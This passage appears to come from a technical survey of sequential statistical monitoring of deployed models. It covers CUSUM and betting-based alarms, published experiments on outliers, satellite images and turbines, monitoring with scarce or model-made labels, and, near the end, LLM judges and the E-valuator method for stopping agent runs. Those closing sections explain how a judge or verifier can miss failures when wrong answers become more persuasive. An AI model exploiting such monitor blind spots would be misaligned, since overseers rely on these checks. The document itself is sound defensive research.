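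With 50 classifiers, a single failing classifier needs a score of 5 million to raise an alarm, while five that fail together need one million each. At a risk of 20%, the lower threshold shortens the delay from about 347 to 311 parts. The classifiers don't have to be independent, so they could all receive photographs from the same camera. But each score must remain valid for an observer who sees all the streams, because the operator may use any of them to decide when to stop.

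If the operator replaces the Shiryaev–Roberts scores with valid wealth processes, the procedure controls the ordinary false discovery rate at every stopping time, but the average run length is infinite and late changes again take longer to detect. An operator who only needs to know that something in the factory has changed can raise an alarm sooner by combining moderate evidence from many streams. Dandapanthula and Ramdas note that identifying the changed streams requires more evidence.

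### Setting the threshold from the costs

Neither 5% nor 10,000 parts has any special justification. *Beyond boundaries* (2024) describes choosing a procedure as balancing the loss from false alarms against the loss from delay, by limiting either one and minimising the other.

If the operator can put a price on both, the threshold for CUSUM follows. Suppose a false alarm costs as much as *F* parts of delay and the classifier fails once in *R* parts. With a threshold *b* and the guaranteed run length, the cost per part is at most about

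*F*/*b* + ln *b* / (0.0444 × *R*),

and this is lowest at *b* = 0.0444 × *F* × *R*. If a false alarm costs as much as 100 parts of delay and a failure occurs once in 100,000 parts, the best threshold is about 444,000, with a delay of 293 parts. False alarms add the equivalent of 23 parts per failure, for a total of about 315.

A threshold ten times too high raises the total to 347 parts. A threshold ten times too low raises it to 466, because false alarms become ten times as frequent while the delay shrinks by only 52 parts. An operator who is unsure of the costs should therefore choose the higher threshold.

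The calculation uses the run length for a risk of exactly 10%. If the operator could rely on a healthy risk of at most 5%, a threshold of about 230 would minimise the cost, and the delay would be only 122 parts. But a benign shift that raised the risk to 10% would then reduce the guaranteed run length to 230 parts.

This way of counting suits a factory that can inspect the classifier and carry on after a false alarm, but not a case where the first false alarm is final, for example because the operator would permanently withdraw the model. The relevant quantity is then the probability of ever raising a false alarm. Tartakovsky describes a version of the problem that adds this probability to the expected delay multiplied by a penalty for each step.

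Many operators are between these cases and will tolerate some false alarms but want few in any one month. Tartakovsky and *A Note on Online Change Point Detection* both mention limiting the probability of a false alarm within any period of fixed length. Under this criterion, CUSUM has the shortest average delay no matter when the change occurs, to first order as false alarms become rare, and the delay no longer grows with the age of the stream.

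## False alarms and delays measured on test streams

The delays calculated for the parts classifier assume independent errors and a single jump in risk. Timans and colleagues measured delays and false alarms on streams of images and turbine recordings, where the risk rises in several steps or gradually. They set both the target and the false-alarm level to 0.1, so a wealth process raises an alarm when it reaches 10. They repeated each experiment 50 times and monitored about a hundred decision cutoffs at once in every run.

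### Outliers, satellite images and turbines

In the first task, a neural network trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs of animals and vehicles, receives a stream that may also contain outliers. The outliers are photographs of house numbers from the SVHN dataset. An image's outlier score is high when the network spreads its probability evenly over the labels, and a cutoff flags every image whose score is at least *ψ*. The loss is 1 if the cutoff flags an ordinary photograph or misses an outlier. Each stream lasts 1,500 steps. One version contains no outliers, and another consists entirely of outliers after an early point. In the stepwise version, the share of outliers rises by five percentage points every 200 steps.

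The second task uses Functional Map of the World (FMoW), a set of satellite images from 2002 to 2017 in 62 categories of building and land use. A network trained on the images up to 2012 outputs every category whose probability exceeds the cutoff. The loss is 1 if the true category is missing from the output. The stream runs for 2,000 steps and switches to the next year's images every 365 steps, as if one image arrived each day. This shift is natural, since people use the same places differently over the years. The miss rate falls slightly in the second year and then rises sharply.

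The third task uses about 12,000 recordings from a naval gas turbine whose compressor gradually wears out. A random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, predicts a coefficient describing the compressor's condition. The output is an interval that extends *ψ* to either side of the prediction, and the loss is 1 if the true coefficient lies outside it. The training data come from the early period, when the compressor is healthy. The model cannot extrapolate to a worn compressor, so its miss rate climbs as wear progresses.

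### The four trackers

The simplest tracker is the running average of the losses, which raises an alarm when it exceeds 10%. It does not account for chance, unlike the lower confidence bound that Podkopaev and Ramdas use. The second tracker is the product wealth with the aGRAPA stake.

The third adds up the terms *λ*_*i*(*z*_*i* − *ε*) instead of multiplying factors. For this sum, Timans and colleagues derive an alarm line that rises with the number of steps *t*:

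√( 2*t* ln(1/*δ*) ), or about 2.15 × √*t* at *δ* = 0.1.

The fourth is an empirical-Bernstein wealth process. It is the process behind the confidence bound for drifting data, with the target in place of the unknown risk and a stake that changes from step to step. At step *t* the stake is the smaller of 0.5 and

√( 2 ln(2/*δ*) / (*s*² × *t* × ln(1 + *t*)) ),

where *s*² is the variance of the earlier losses. For a given variance, this stake shrinks as the stream gets older. After 1,000 steps with a variance of 0.16, as at a risk of 20%, it is about 0.07, while aGRAPA would stake 0.59 on an average loss of 20%.

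Any tracker can also use a sliding window, which keeps only the most recent observations. The table below gives mean delays in steps for streams that deliver one observation per step. The fourth column gives the share of cutoffs at which the running average raised a false alarm in more than 10% of runs. The other three trackers raised no false alarms in these experiments.

| Stream | Window | Running average | Cutoffs above the false-alarm level | Product wealth | Summed terms | Empirical-Bernstein wealth |
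|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stepwise outliers | none | 408 | 4% | 563 | 694 | 807 |
| Stepwise outliers | 50 | 77 | 71% | 349 | 444 | 833 |
| Satellite images | none | 166 | 2% | 262 | 340 | 324 |
| Satellite images | 50 | 101 | 6% | 239 | 309 | 334 |
| Turbine | none | 1,373 | 0% | 1,416 | 1,469 | 3,527 |
| Turbine | 50 | 146 | 9% | 394 | 438 | 1,077 |

Among the three trackers without false alarms, the product wealth is the fastest in every row. Individual delays vary widely. Without a window, the product wealth's delays on the satellite images have a standard deviation of 313 steps around a mean of 262, partly because some cutoffs fail suddenly and others drift slowly past the target.

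### Why the delays are so long without a window

If a cutoff misses every outlier and never flags an ordinary photograph, its risk equals the share of outliers in the stream. In the stepwise stream, this risk is 0%, 5% and 10% for 200 steps each, then rises to 15% at step 601, where it first exceeds the 10% target. The running average still includes the early low-risk steps, so it passes 10% only just after step 1,000, about 400 steps late.

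The product wealth cannot grow before then either, because aGRAPA stakes nothing until the average exceeds the target. By the same first-order arithmetic, it then takes about another 160 steps to reach 10, for a total delay of about 560 steps. Both delay estimates are close to the published means of 408 and 563, although those means average over cutoffs with other error rates.

The turbine stream has the same problem on a larger scale, because the compressor stays healthy for longer. The product wealth's delay is only 43 steps longer than the running average's, which suggests that nearly all of it comes from waiting for the average to pass 10%. By then the miss rate is high and the wealth grows quickly. A window of 200 steps cuts the product wealth's delay from 1,416 steps to 419.

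The empirical-Bernstein process keeps a positive stake even before the average passes the target. It therefore loses capital while the risk is below the target, and then bets too little to recover it quickly. Its delay in the stepwise stream may be understated. For the cutoff that misses every outlier, only 900 steps remain once the risk exceeds the target, so no measured delay can be longer than that. The mean delay of 807 steps suggests that many runs ended without an alarm.

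### What a short window does to the running average

Limiting the running average to the last 50 steps reduces its delay from 408 steps to 77, but its false-alarm rate then exceeds the permitted level at 71% of the cutoffs. With only 50 losses in the window, six errors are enough to trigger an alarm. The probability that 50 independent losses include at least six errors is 3.8% if the risk is 5%, and 38% if the risk is exactly 10%, which the operator still accepts. With the cutoff that misses every outlier, the risk stays at 10% for 200 steps. This period contains four non-overlapping windows, and the probability that at least one of them causes a false alarm is 86%. Checking the overlapping windows as well raises this probability further.

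The false alarms also make the running average look faster than it is. Timans and colleagues subtract the time of the violation from the time of the alarm, so an alarm that comes 300 steps too early counts as a delay of −300. With a ten-step window, the running average has a mean delay of −226 steps in the streams without outliers. Its mean delay of 77 steps in the stepwise stream therefore includes both real delays and premature alarms.

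For the product wealth, the same window changes the stake instead of triggering an alarm directly. At a risk of 5%, six errors in 50 losses make the gambler stake about 0.19 on the next loss. If the next answer is correct, the gambler loses about 2% of the capital. Since this happens on only about 4% of steps, the gambler still has most of the capital when the violation begins and starts betting soon after. Shortening the window to ten steps raises the mean delay again, from 349 steps to 394, because two errors in ten losses produce a stake of 0.59 and the gambler places many more losing bets.

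The running average sometimes does better than the wealth process. With a window of 200, its delay on the turbine data was 293 steps, compared with 419 for the product wealth, and it raised no false alarms in 50 runs at any cutoff. An operator who expected data like this would choose the running average. But with the same window, it raised at least one false alarm at 26% of the cutoffs on the stepwise outlier stream, and an operator who does not know how the data will change cannot tell which stream the deployment will resemble.

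### Does the window keep the guarantee?

The false-alarm bound holds if the window only sets the stake, but not if it also drops old factors from the wealth. The paper does not specify which version produced the results. It describes the window as applicable to any tracker and gives the mean and variance used to set the stake as one example of what the window affects.

The published delays suggest that the empirical-Bernstein process kept factors older than ten steps in its wealth. With a stake of at most 0.5, ten factors can multiply to 10 only if the average loss over those ten steps is at least 56%. The cutoff that misses every outlier has an error rate of at most 35% by the end of the stepwise stream. If a ten-step window removed all older factors, the process would almost never raise an alarm at such cutoffs, and larger samples at each step would not help. But the mean delay fell from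 865 steps to 598 when each step supplied 50 observations instead of one.

It is less clear for the product wealth, which uses larger stakes. The absence of false alarms does not resolve this, since a product of only the last 50 factors might also cause few within 1,500 steps. The difference would matter in a deployment that runs for years, so an operator should apply the window only to the estimates and keep every factor in the wealth.

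### Batches and burn-in

Timans and colleagues also let *B* observations arrive at each step, with *B* equal to 10 or 50. They compute the betting factor for each observation and multiply the wealth by the average of these factors:

1 + *λ*_*t*(average loss in the batch − *ε*).

This is a single bet on the batch's average loss. That average also lies between 0 and 1, so the guarantee is unchanged.

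The delays appear to shrink as batches grow, but they count steps and not labels. When all images become outliers early in the stream, the product wealth without a window has these mean delays:

| Batch size | Burn-in (steps) | Delay (steps) | Delay (labels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 91 | 91 |
| 10 | 10 | 28 | 280 |
| 50 | 2 | 23 | 1,150 |

The number of labels rises more than twelvefold. Timans and colleagues acknowledge that faster detection in steps need not reduce the cost of sampling.

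No tracker may raise an alarm during the burn-in, which lasts 100/*B* steps, rounded down. Moving from single observations to batches of 10 shortens the burn-in by 90 steps but the delay by only 63, so the shorter burn-in could explain the whole improvement. A burn-in cannot raise a wealth process's false-alarm probability, because it only removes opportunities for an alarm. But a model that fails on its first day will go undetected for at least 100 labels. The burn-in matters much more for the running average, because without it a single error among the first nine labels would raise an alarm.

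One bet per batch also uses the labels inefficiently. Suppose the parts classifier's risk is 20% and labels arrive in batches of 50. The average loss varies little between batches, so if aGRAPA estimates the variance from these averages, its stake will exceed the cap of 5 that Timans and colleagues impose. At the cap, a typical batch multiplies the wealth by about 1.5, and the wealth reaches 10 after about six batches, or 300 labels. Betting on the same labels one at a time, with aGRAPA's long-run stake of 0.59, takes about 64 labels. An operator can still do this with batched labels by putting them in a fixed order and updating the stake after each one. If the observations in a batch are independent, the bound on false alarms stays the same.

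In the immediate-shift results with single observations, the running average took 104 steps to raise an alarm, longer than the product wealth's 91. The average should normally raise its alarm first, because aGRAPA stakes nothing until the running average exceeds 10%. The paper does not explain the reversal, and a similar gap of 10 to 13 steps appears with larger batches. Differences of a few steps between the trackers should therefore carry little weight.

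### The flaw in the summed process's guarantee

Timans and colleagues state that the summed process has the same false-alarm guarantee as the product. They base its alarm line on the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality, which limits the probability that a sum of bounded terms is large at one step chosen in advance, but not the probability that the sum ever crosses a line that rises with √*t*. Using the inequality to check the sum at every step is the same error as repeating a fixed-sample significance test after every label.

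The derivation also assumes that no term exceeds 1 in size, but the rules permit a constant stake of 5, which can produce a term of 4.5. With that stake, the bound fails even for a single planned check. Suppose the parts classifier's risk is exactly 10% and the operator checks the sum once, after two parts. One error and one correct answer give a sum of 4.5 − 0.5 = 4, which is above the alarm line of 3.03. Two errors give an even higher sum, so the probability of a false alarm is the probability of at least one error in two parts, which is 19%, nearly twice the permitted 10%.

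The aGRAPA rule avoids this second problem when observations arrive singly and losses are either 0 or 1, because its stakes stay at or below 1.11 and no term exceeds 1. Repeated checks then cause few false alarms within a realistic period. At a constant stake of 1 and a risk of exactly 10%, the alarm line is about seven standard deviations above the expected sum. A false alarm is still certain eventually, but is not expected within any plausible deployment. This explains how the summed process could produce no false alarms in the experiments despite the gap in its proof. With batches or fractional losses, the estimated variance can be much smaller and the stake can reach 5, so the line protects less against false alarms.

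An operator who knows when the stream will end can repair the guarantee. If no term exceeds 1 in size, a version of the same inequality covers all checks up to step *N*, provided that the alarm line stays at √(2*N* ln(1/*δ*)). For 1,500 steps this line is at 83, while the published line is only at 53 after 600 steps. The repaired tracker would therefore usually be slower to raise an alarm, and the summed process was already slower than the product wealth in every row of the table. The product wealth needs no such repair, even when the end of the stream is unknown.

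### How much fifty runs can establish

A cutoff with a false-alarm probability of 5.8% has a 5% chance of producing no false alarms in 50 runs. The experiments are therefore consistent with the permitted level of 10% but cannot show that the real rate is close to zero. Testing a hundred cutoffs adds less evidence than a hundred independent tests would, because all the cutoffs are tested on the same streams and neighbouring cutoffs make nearly the same errors.

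Chance also affects the results for the running average. A cutoff counts as exceeding the false-alarm level if at least six of its 50 runs contain a false alarm, which would happen 38% of the time if its true rate were exactly 10%. Chance could explain the 4% of cutoffs (only four) above the level in the stepwise stream without a window, but not the 71% with a 50-step window.

The time at which a violation begins is an estimate. Timans and colleagues approximate the true risk at each step with a large extra sample, for example of 1,000 observations. For a cutoff with a true risk of 9%, an estimate from a sample of that size exceeds 10% about one time in eight. If the first high estimate marks the start of the violation, as their definitions imply, some cutoffs count as failing while their risk is still acceptable. Later alarms at those cutoffs would then count as slow detections instead of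 false alarms, which could hide errors by any of the four trackers.

A later study, *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (2025), also reports reliable detection with no false alarms, for models that adapt to new data while in use.

Timans and colleagues did not include CUSUM or an e-detector, so their experiments show only that the product wealth is faster than two other wealth-like scores and more reliable than a raw average. A rough calculation suggests that a change-point procedure might not have been much faster here. For the cutoff that misses every outlier, a CUSUM threshold of 6,000 limits the probability of a false alarm during the 600 healthy steps to 10%. With a constant stake of 10/9, CUSUM would detect the violation after about 380 steps, compared with a mean of 349 for the product wealth with a 50-step window. But the healthy period in this stream is short, and a longer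 one would be a harder test for the product wealth, which never replaces the capital it loses.

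## Monitoring when labels are late, few or missing

The monitors described so far need the loss for every output. An inspector supplies it for the parts classifier, but many operators have no inspector. Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, mention medical diagnosis and credit scoring, where a model predicts something that has not happened yet. A lender may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays, and never learns what rejected applicants would have done. The need for labels is the strongest practical objection to risk monitoring. How much of the guarantee still holds depends on whether the labels are late, expensive or absent.

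### Late labels

If the inspector reports on each part only after the classifier has sorted another 500, the monitor can still process the losses in the order of classification. The wealth then takes the same values as it would without the delay, but 500 parts later, so the false-alarm bound is unchanged. If detecting a risk of 20% takes 67 labels, the alarm comes about 567 parts after the failure.

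The stake on a part may depend on the losses of all earlier parts, since their labels have arrived by then, but not on later news about the part itself. If the gambler raises the stake on part 300 because a customer complains about it before the inspector reports, the bet is no longer fair and Ville's inequality does not apply.

Processing labels in order of arrival can also break the guarantee. Customers might report the classifier's errors within a week, while the factory confirms correct answers only after a year. The first losses to arrive would then all be errors, even at a risk of 5%. With a stake of 10/9, five errors lift the wealth to 32, above a threshold of 20. Processing labels in the order the parts were classified prevents this, but one lost label would stop the monitor indefinitely. The operator can set a deadline in advance and count any part still unlabelled by then as correct.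 This can only lower the recorded loss, so the false-alarm bound still holds, although real failures take longer to detect.

When labels are delayed, the claim about the current risk also needs a more careful definition. For example, a classifier might process items in pairs, getting both wrong with probability 10% and both right otherwise. If the first label arrives only after the second item has been classified, each item seems to have a risk of 10% given the labels available at the time. But a stake of 10/9 on both items multiplies the expected wealth by 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 0.79, or about 1.11. The false-alarm bound therefore covers only the claim about the expected loss given all earlier losses, including those not yet reported. Under that definition, the second item has a risk of 100% if the first was wrong, so an alarm is correct.

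### Inspecting a random share of the outputs

When labels are expensive, the operator can have the inspector check a random 10% of parts. The monitor bets on those parts and leaves the wealth unchanged for the rest. Let *R* be 1 for an inspected part and 0 otherwise. The betting factor is

1 + *λR*(*z* − *ε*).

A coin flip decides *R* independently of the loss, so the expected factor is 1 + 0.1 × *λ* × (current risk − *ε*). This is at most 1 while the claim is true, so the guarantee still holds. At a risk of 20%, reaching a wealth of 20 still takes about 67 labels, but collecting them now takes about 675 parts.

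An operator might prefer to inspect suspicious photographs more often, for example half of the blurred ones and one in twenty of the sharp ones. The inspected parts then no longer represent the stream. If two in ten photographs are blurred, the classifier's risk is 8%, but the error rate among inspected parts is 23%, and the monitor above would tend to raise a false alarm. The remedy is to divide each bet by the probability *π* of inspecting that photograph:

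1 + *λR*(*z* − *ε*)/*π*.

For any given photograph, *R*/*π* has an expected value of 1 and does not depend on the loss, so the expected factor is 1 + *λ* × (current risk − *ε*), the same as if the inspector had checked every part. To keep the wealth positive, the stake *λ* must stay below the smallest inspection probability divided by *ε*, which is 0.5 here.

The effect on speed depends on where the errors occur. On validation data, with one photograph in ten blurred, this rule inspects 9.5% of parts. If a failure raises the blurred share to six in ten, the risk rises to 20% and the rule inspects 32% of parts. With the best constant stake, the wealth then reaches 20 after about 244 parts, compared with 710 if the inspector checks 9.5% of parts uniformly at random. But if the blurred share stays at one in ten and errors on sharp photographs push the risk to 20%, the weighted monitor needs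 about 1,090 parts, because the inspector rarely checks the parts with these errors and each error found carries a large weight.

### Letting the inputs decide when to buy labels

Cao examines how much the inputs can help a monitor with a limited labelling budget. Like Timans and colleagues, Cao tests the claim that the current risk is at or below a target. In one example, a model trained on California census data predicts people's incomes. The inputs from Washington, DC and South Dakota differ from California's by similar amounts, yet the error rate falls from 17.1% to 14.9% in DC and rises to 27.8% in South Dakota. Because a change in the inputs doesn't show whether the risk has risen, Cao uses it only to decide when to request labels and bases the alarm on the labels alone.

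A rule that ignores the inputs has to wait for its next label before it can suspect anything. If the inspector checks every hundredth part, a failure just after one check goes unseen for 99 parts. Cao proves that no cleverer schedule avoids this wait. For a rule that chooses its checks from earlier labels and inspects at most a share *b* of healthy parts, the worst-case delay is at least about

ln(alarm threshold) / growth rate + 1/*b*,

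to first order for high thresholds and small budgets. For a risk of 20%, a threshold of 10,000 and *b* = 1%, this formula gives 207 + 100 = 307 parts. The budget applies only to healthy data, so a rule may inspect every part once it has become suspicious. Inspecting a constant 1% would take about 20,700 parts.

Cao compares three rules. An input rule divides the stream into blocks and requests every label in a block if the average input in the previous block looked unusual. A label rule requests every label until the results look healthy and then pauses for a fixed time. A combined rule splits the budget between these two. All three decide before an input arrives whether to request its label, so they do not need the weights *π*.

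In a simulation where the risk rose from 7% to 14% against a target of 10%, the input rule took about 1,300 steps to raise an alarm with every budget. The fastest of 12 label rules took 4,692 steps with the largest budget and 20,601 with the smallest. On two census tasks, the best of three label rules took 3.4 to 19.5 times as long as the input rule when the model moved from California to states where it performed worse.

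These results depend on the harmful change also appearing in the inputs. Cao tested the opposite case by raising the error rate without changing the inputs. The table gives mean delays in steps over 500 runs. Runs with no alarm within 200,000 steps count as 200,000, and the number of such runs is in brackets.

| Task and labelling budget | Label rule | Input rule | Combined rule |
|---|---|---|---|
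| Income, 1% | 4,906 (0) | 136,060 (153) | 9,614 (0) |
| Travel time, 0.2% | 42,502 (2) | 200,000 (500) | 70,236 (49) |

Cao addresses this weakness with the combined rule, which is slower than the label rule here because only part of its budget is for labels of this kind. Cao also proves that if the inputs don't change, the wait of 1/*b* applies to every rule, including those that use the inputs.

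The input rule also requests many labels after benign shifts. In DC, where the model had improved, it requested more than 99.7% of all labels, because the budget limits requests only on data like California's. A variant that resets after checking requested fewer labels, but Cao evaluated it only on the income task. Misleading inputs can delay an alarm or waste labels, but they can't weaken the bound on false alarms. An operator who can pay for occasional bursts of labelling gets a much faster monitor without a new assumption about the errors.

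### Correcting model-made labels with a few true ones

A second model can also label the parts the inspector does not check. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* combines such labels with a few true ones. It tests whether the running risk exceeds the validation risk plus a tolerance, as Podkopaev and Ramdas do. In the experiments, each step has one input with a true label and 15 without.

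For every input, the monitor computes a predicted loss by treating the second model's label as correct. The estimate of the current risk is

*η* × (average predicted loss on the unlabelled inputs) + average true loss − *η* × (average predicted loss on the labelled inputs),

where *η* sets how much the estimate relies on the second model. The two predicted averages have the same expected value if the labelled inputs are a random sample from the same step. They cancel on average, leaving the true risk.

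This cancellation protects the monitor when the second model fails under the same shift as the first. Suppose the parts classifier's risk rises to 20%, but the second model makes most of the same mistakes and disagrees with it on only 4% of parts. A monitor that relied only on the second model's predictions would estimate the risk at 4%. With *η* = 1, the corrected estimate averages 4% + 20% − 4% = 20%. A poor second model can slow the monitor, but it cannot bias the estimate. The guarantee therefore needs no assumption about the second model's quality, although it needs at least one true label at every step.

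A good second model speeds up detection by making the estimate less variable. The weight that minimises the variance is

*η* = covariance of true and predicted loss / ((1 + *n*/*N*) × variance of predicted loss),

with *n* labelled and *N* unlabelled inputs per step. The monitor estimates this weight from the previous 60 steps, so it depends only on past data. If the second model's predictions stop tracking the true losses, the covariance shrinks and the weight falls.

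The drawback is that the estimate can now lie anywhere between −*η* and 1 + *η*. The confidence bound requires values between 0 and 1, so the monitor has to compress the scale, which also shrinks any excess risk. For example, if true and predicted losses have equal variances and a correlation of 0.8, the weight *η* is 0.75 and an excess of 10 points shrinks to 4. By the first-order arithmetic used earlier for equal weighting, a risk of 12% against a target of 10% takes about 1,100 steps to reach a wealth of 20, compared with 1,780 with true labels alone. At a risk of 20%, it takes 126 steps, compared with 134. The second model helps most with small violations, where random variation in the losses causes most of the wait.

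The published gains are modest. In an image experiment with gradually increasing noise, the risk passed its limit at step 600. The corrected monitor raised an alarm at about step 760, and the monitor with only true labels at about step 800. The model's own predictions can also serve as labels, but the ordinary error loss is then always zero, so it is uninformative. Self-labelling moved the alarm from step 790 to step 760 when the loss was the squared error of the predicted probabilities.

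Another experiment monitored a small language model, Qwen2-VL-2B, that answered exam and general-knowledge questions. From step 200, the stream included questions that a larger model had also failed to answer. The risk passed its limit at step 280. The alarm came at about step 530 with true labels alone, at step 509 with help from a second model with 3 billion parameters, and at step 450 with help from GPT-4.1. The false-alarm level in the experiments was 25% unless stated otherwise, much higher than an operator would usually choose. In a separate check on streams without a harmful change, the false-alarm rate stayed below its 15% target at every step.

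### Monitoring with no new labels

A monitor that never receives true labels after deployment cannot reliably detect every kind of failure. For example, a classifier might inspect indistinguishable photographs from two factories and be accurate only in the first. In the second, a new alloy has turned a harmless kind of scratch into a defect, so many of its answers are wrong. The monitor receives the same data in both factories, so it is equally likely to raise an alarm in each. If its chance of a false alarm in the first factory is at most 5%, its chance of catching the failure in the second is also at most 5%. A label-free method therefore has to assume some connection between the inputs and the errors.

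Amoukou and colleagues make this connection with a second model that predicts the size of the first model's error. They train it on labelled data from before deployment, then use more labelled data to choose two cutoffs. A true error above the first cutoff counts as large, and the second model flags an input when its predicted error is above the second. They choose the cutoffs to catch as many large errors as possible while limiting the share of flags that are wrong, typically to 20%. The second model only has to rank inputs roughly by error, which is easier than predicting the error's size.

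Suppose the parts classifier errs on 5% of parts in the validation data. The second model correctly flags errors on 4% of the photographs and falsely flags another 0.5%, so it flags 4.5% in total. After deployment, the flagged share rises to 15.5%. If false flags are still no more than 0.5% of all photographs, the classifier errs on at least 15% of parts. The monitor computes a lower confidence bound on this figure and compares it with the validation risk, as Podkopaev and Ramdas do.

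The tested claim is that the running share of large errors has not risen above its validation level by more than the tolerance. For a loss of 0 or 1, this share is the running risk. The bound on false alarms requires that the average rate of false flags up to each step be no higher than in validation.

Amoukou and colleagues also propose a more sensitive test, which they use in their main experiments. It compares the rate of flagged errors in deployment with the 4% rate of flagged errors in validation, instead of the total validation error rate of 5%. The test therefore detects a rise in flagged errors, which can happen without a rise in total risk. If flagged errors rose from 4% to 5% while unflagged errors fell from 1% to zero, the total risk would be the same, but with a tolerance of zero an alarm would count as correct.

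#### How often the assumption fails

A benign shift can break the assumption. Suppose the second model flags every blurred photograph. On validation data it flags 10% of photographs, of which 3.2 points are errors and 6.8 points are false flags. If the blurred share doubles, the calculation gives a minimum risk of 20% − 6.8% = 13.2%, although the true risk is 8%. The limit on false flags excludes such a crude second model and keeps the problem small when a shift only makes the flagged kind of input more common. It does not help if the flags become less accurate.

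Amoukou and colleagues report that their assumption held in only about half of their experiments. Where it failed, the excess of false flags was usually less than one percentage point. They argue that an excess this small has little effect, and that a large one would require a shift specifically toward the rare inputs that look difficult but are not. This is reasonable if the tolerance is several percentage points and the risk is well within it. But if the risk is close to the limit, an excess of one point can cause a false alarm in a long stream, because the confidence margin shrinks as data accumulate. The operator could subtract the excess from the lower bound, but would need labels to measure the excess.

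In their experiments, flagging worked better than using the predicted errors directly. Across many artificial shifts in four datasets, the flagging method detected 83% of harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. Averaging the predicted errors detected 67%, with 41% false alarms. The second models explained only 10% to 26% of the variation in the errors. For each method, a shift counted as harmful if that method raised an alarm when given the true errors, so the detection and false alarm rates measure how well each method does without labels, not which definition of harm is better.

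In a test on census data, Amoukou and colleagues trained a model on each state's 2014 data and ran it on the other states and later years. They counted any increase in the error rate as harmful. The flagging method detected 48% of harmful shifts, and only 1.9% of its alarms were false. Averaging the predicted errors detected 1% of harmful shifts. An operator could take an alarm from the flagging method seriously, but the absence of an alarm would be weak evidence that the error rate had not risen.

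### Models that adapt while in use

In test-time adaptation, a deployed model updates its parameters on new, unlabeled inputs, for example by making its predictions more confident. This can keep it accurate for longer, but the updates sometimes ruin the model without visible signs. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* tests whether the running risk of the whole sequence of adapted models exceeds the original model's validation risk by more than a tolerance.

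If true labels are available, the extension is simple. The monitor uses the loss of whichever model made each prediction. That model depends only on data up to the present step, which the confidence bound for drifting data allows.

Without labels, the method uses the model's uncertainty, defined as 1 minus the highest probability it gives to any class. It flags an input when this uncertainty exceeds a cutoff. The share of large losses always equals

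flagged share − false flags + missed large losses.

The method assumes that, on average, false flags do not exceed the validation rate by more than the share of missed large losses. It follows that

running risk ≥ *c* × (average flagged share − false-flag rate in validation),

where *c* is the cutoff for a large loss, since each such loss adds at least *c*. This assumption is weaker than that of Amoukou and colleagues, because missed errors can offset additional false flags. The method also doesn't require the model's probabilities to be accurate. They only have to separate likely errors from likely correct answers.

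After each update, the monitor runs the adapted model on the original labelled calibration data and resets the uncertainty cutoff to the value with the highest F1 score, which penalises both false flags and missed errors. Without this step, an update that made the model more confident could reduce the number of flags even if accuracy had fallen. Recalibration also helps if the model collapses completely. If the model now gets most of the calibration data wrong, the new cutoff flags nearly everything, and the flagged share of the stream rises.

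But the calibration data are old, so they do not reveal when a model that is still accurate on them is confidently wrong on new inputs. These errors count as missed large losses, which do not violate the assumption. They leave the lower bound valid but too low to trigger an alarm, so the assumption protects against false alarms but not missed ones.

The later work on corrected labels includes an example of such a missed alarm. On the image stream in which the risk passed its limit at step 600, the uncertainty method, used without adaptation, raised no alarm during the experiment, while monitoring with one true label per step raised one at about step 800. This is a single comparison by the developers of a competing method, but it agrees with the argument from the two factories that no amount of unlabelled data can replace the evidence from even a few true labels.

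### When a judge supplies the loss

For a language model, the loss often comes from another model. A classifier may score an answer's toxicity, or a second language model may judge whether the answer is correct. A wealth process can bet on these scores, but its guarantee then applies to the scores and not to the true risk.

Suppose a judge misses 40% of wrong answers and rejects 3% of correct ones. The operator accepts a true error rate of 10%, at which the judge rejects 8.7% of all answers, so the operator sets that as the target for the judge's rejections. An update then raises the true error rate to 20% but also makes the wrong answers more persuasive, so the judge misses 90% of them. The judge then rejects 4.4% of all answers, and the wealth falls even though the true risk is twice what the operator accepts. A test for any change in the scores could detect the drop, but it would raise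 the same alarm if the model had improved. Checking a random sample of answers by hand and using it to correct the judge's scores, as in the experiment with Qwen2-VL-2B, restores a guarantee about the true risk.

#### Stopping an agent's run

*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) uses a judge's scores to monitor a single run of an AI agent, a language model that works through a task in steps such as searches, calculations or pieces of code. After each step, the judge, called a verifier, scores the work so far. The method tests the claim that the run will end in a correct answer, so a false alarm means stopping a run that would have succeeded. The method has no risk target and does not test whether the agent's overall failure rate has become too high.

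It tracks Wald's likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the verifier's scores so far among failed runs divided by their probability among successful runs. If both probabilities were known, the ratio would be a valid wealth process with the usual alarm threshold of 1/*δ*. Sadhuka and colleagues instead estimate the ratio. For each step, they train a simple classifier on past runs to predict success from the scores up to that point, then convert its prediction into a likelihood ratio.

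An estimated ratio need not satisfy Ville's inequality, so they set the alarm threshold from data. They take successful runs not used for training, called calibration runs, and record the highest ratio each one reached. The threshold is one of the largest of these values, chosen so that, with high probability over the calibration runs, at most the permitted share of future successful runs will exceed it. For a total false-alarm level of 5%, divided as in their experiments, this takes at least 116 calibration runs, and with fewer the method never stops a run.

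This step is necessary even if the verifier's probabilities are accurate. Sadhuka and colleagues give the example of a verifier that assigns a success probability of 0.5% to 99% of runs and 50% to the rest, and is right on average in both groups. Stopping every run with a score below 1% would stop about half of all successful runs, because the larger group has so many runs that it contains about as many successes as the smaller one.

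They tested the method on six sets of mathematics problems and other questions, with three agents. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, they allowed a false-alarm rate of 40%. The method stopped 78% of failing runs and 31% of successful ones. Using the verifier's raw score as the cutoff stopped 84% of failing runs but also 60% of successful ones. Applying the calibrated threshold to the raw scores, without the likelihood ratio, kept false alarms to 12% but caught only 36% of failures.

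The savings were smaller than these rates suggest. On a set of competition mathematics problems, stopping runs early cut token use to 84% of the original (tokens are the units of text a language model processes) and reduced accuracy from 57% to 49%, or 86% of its original value. Skipping 16% of the problems at random would have saved about as many tokens and kept about 84% of the accuracy. The gain was clearer in the best reported case, where 80% of the tokens kept 90% of the accuracy.

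The guarantee requires new successful runs to come from the same distribution as the calibration runs. If an update changes the agent's style, the verifier may give low scores to good work, and the method may stop far more successful runs than permitted. If the verifier starts to approve bad work, failing runs continue to the end. Sadhuka and colleagues state their guarantee relative to the calibration set and do not claim that it holds after such a shift. An operator therefore needs to check the final answers of some runs, including some that the method would have stopped, and can use the results as losses in a separate risk monitor.
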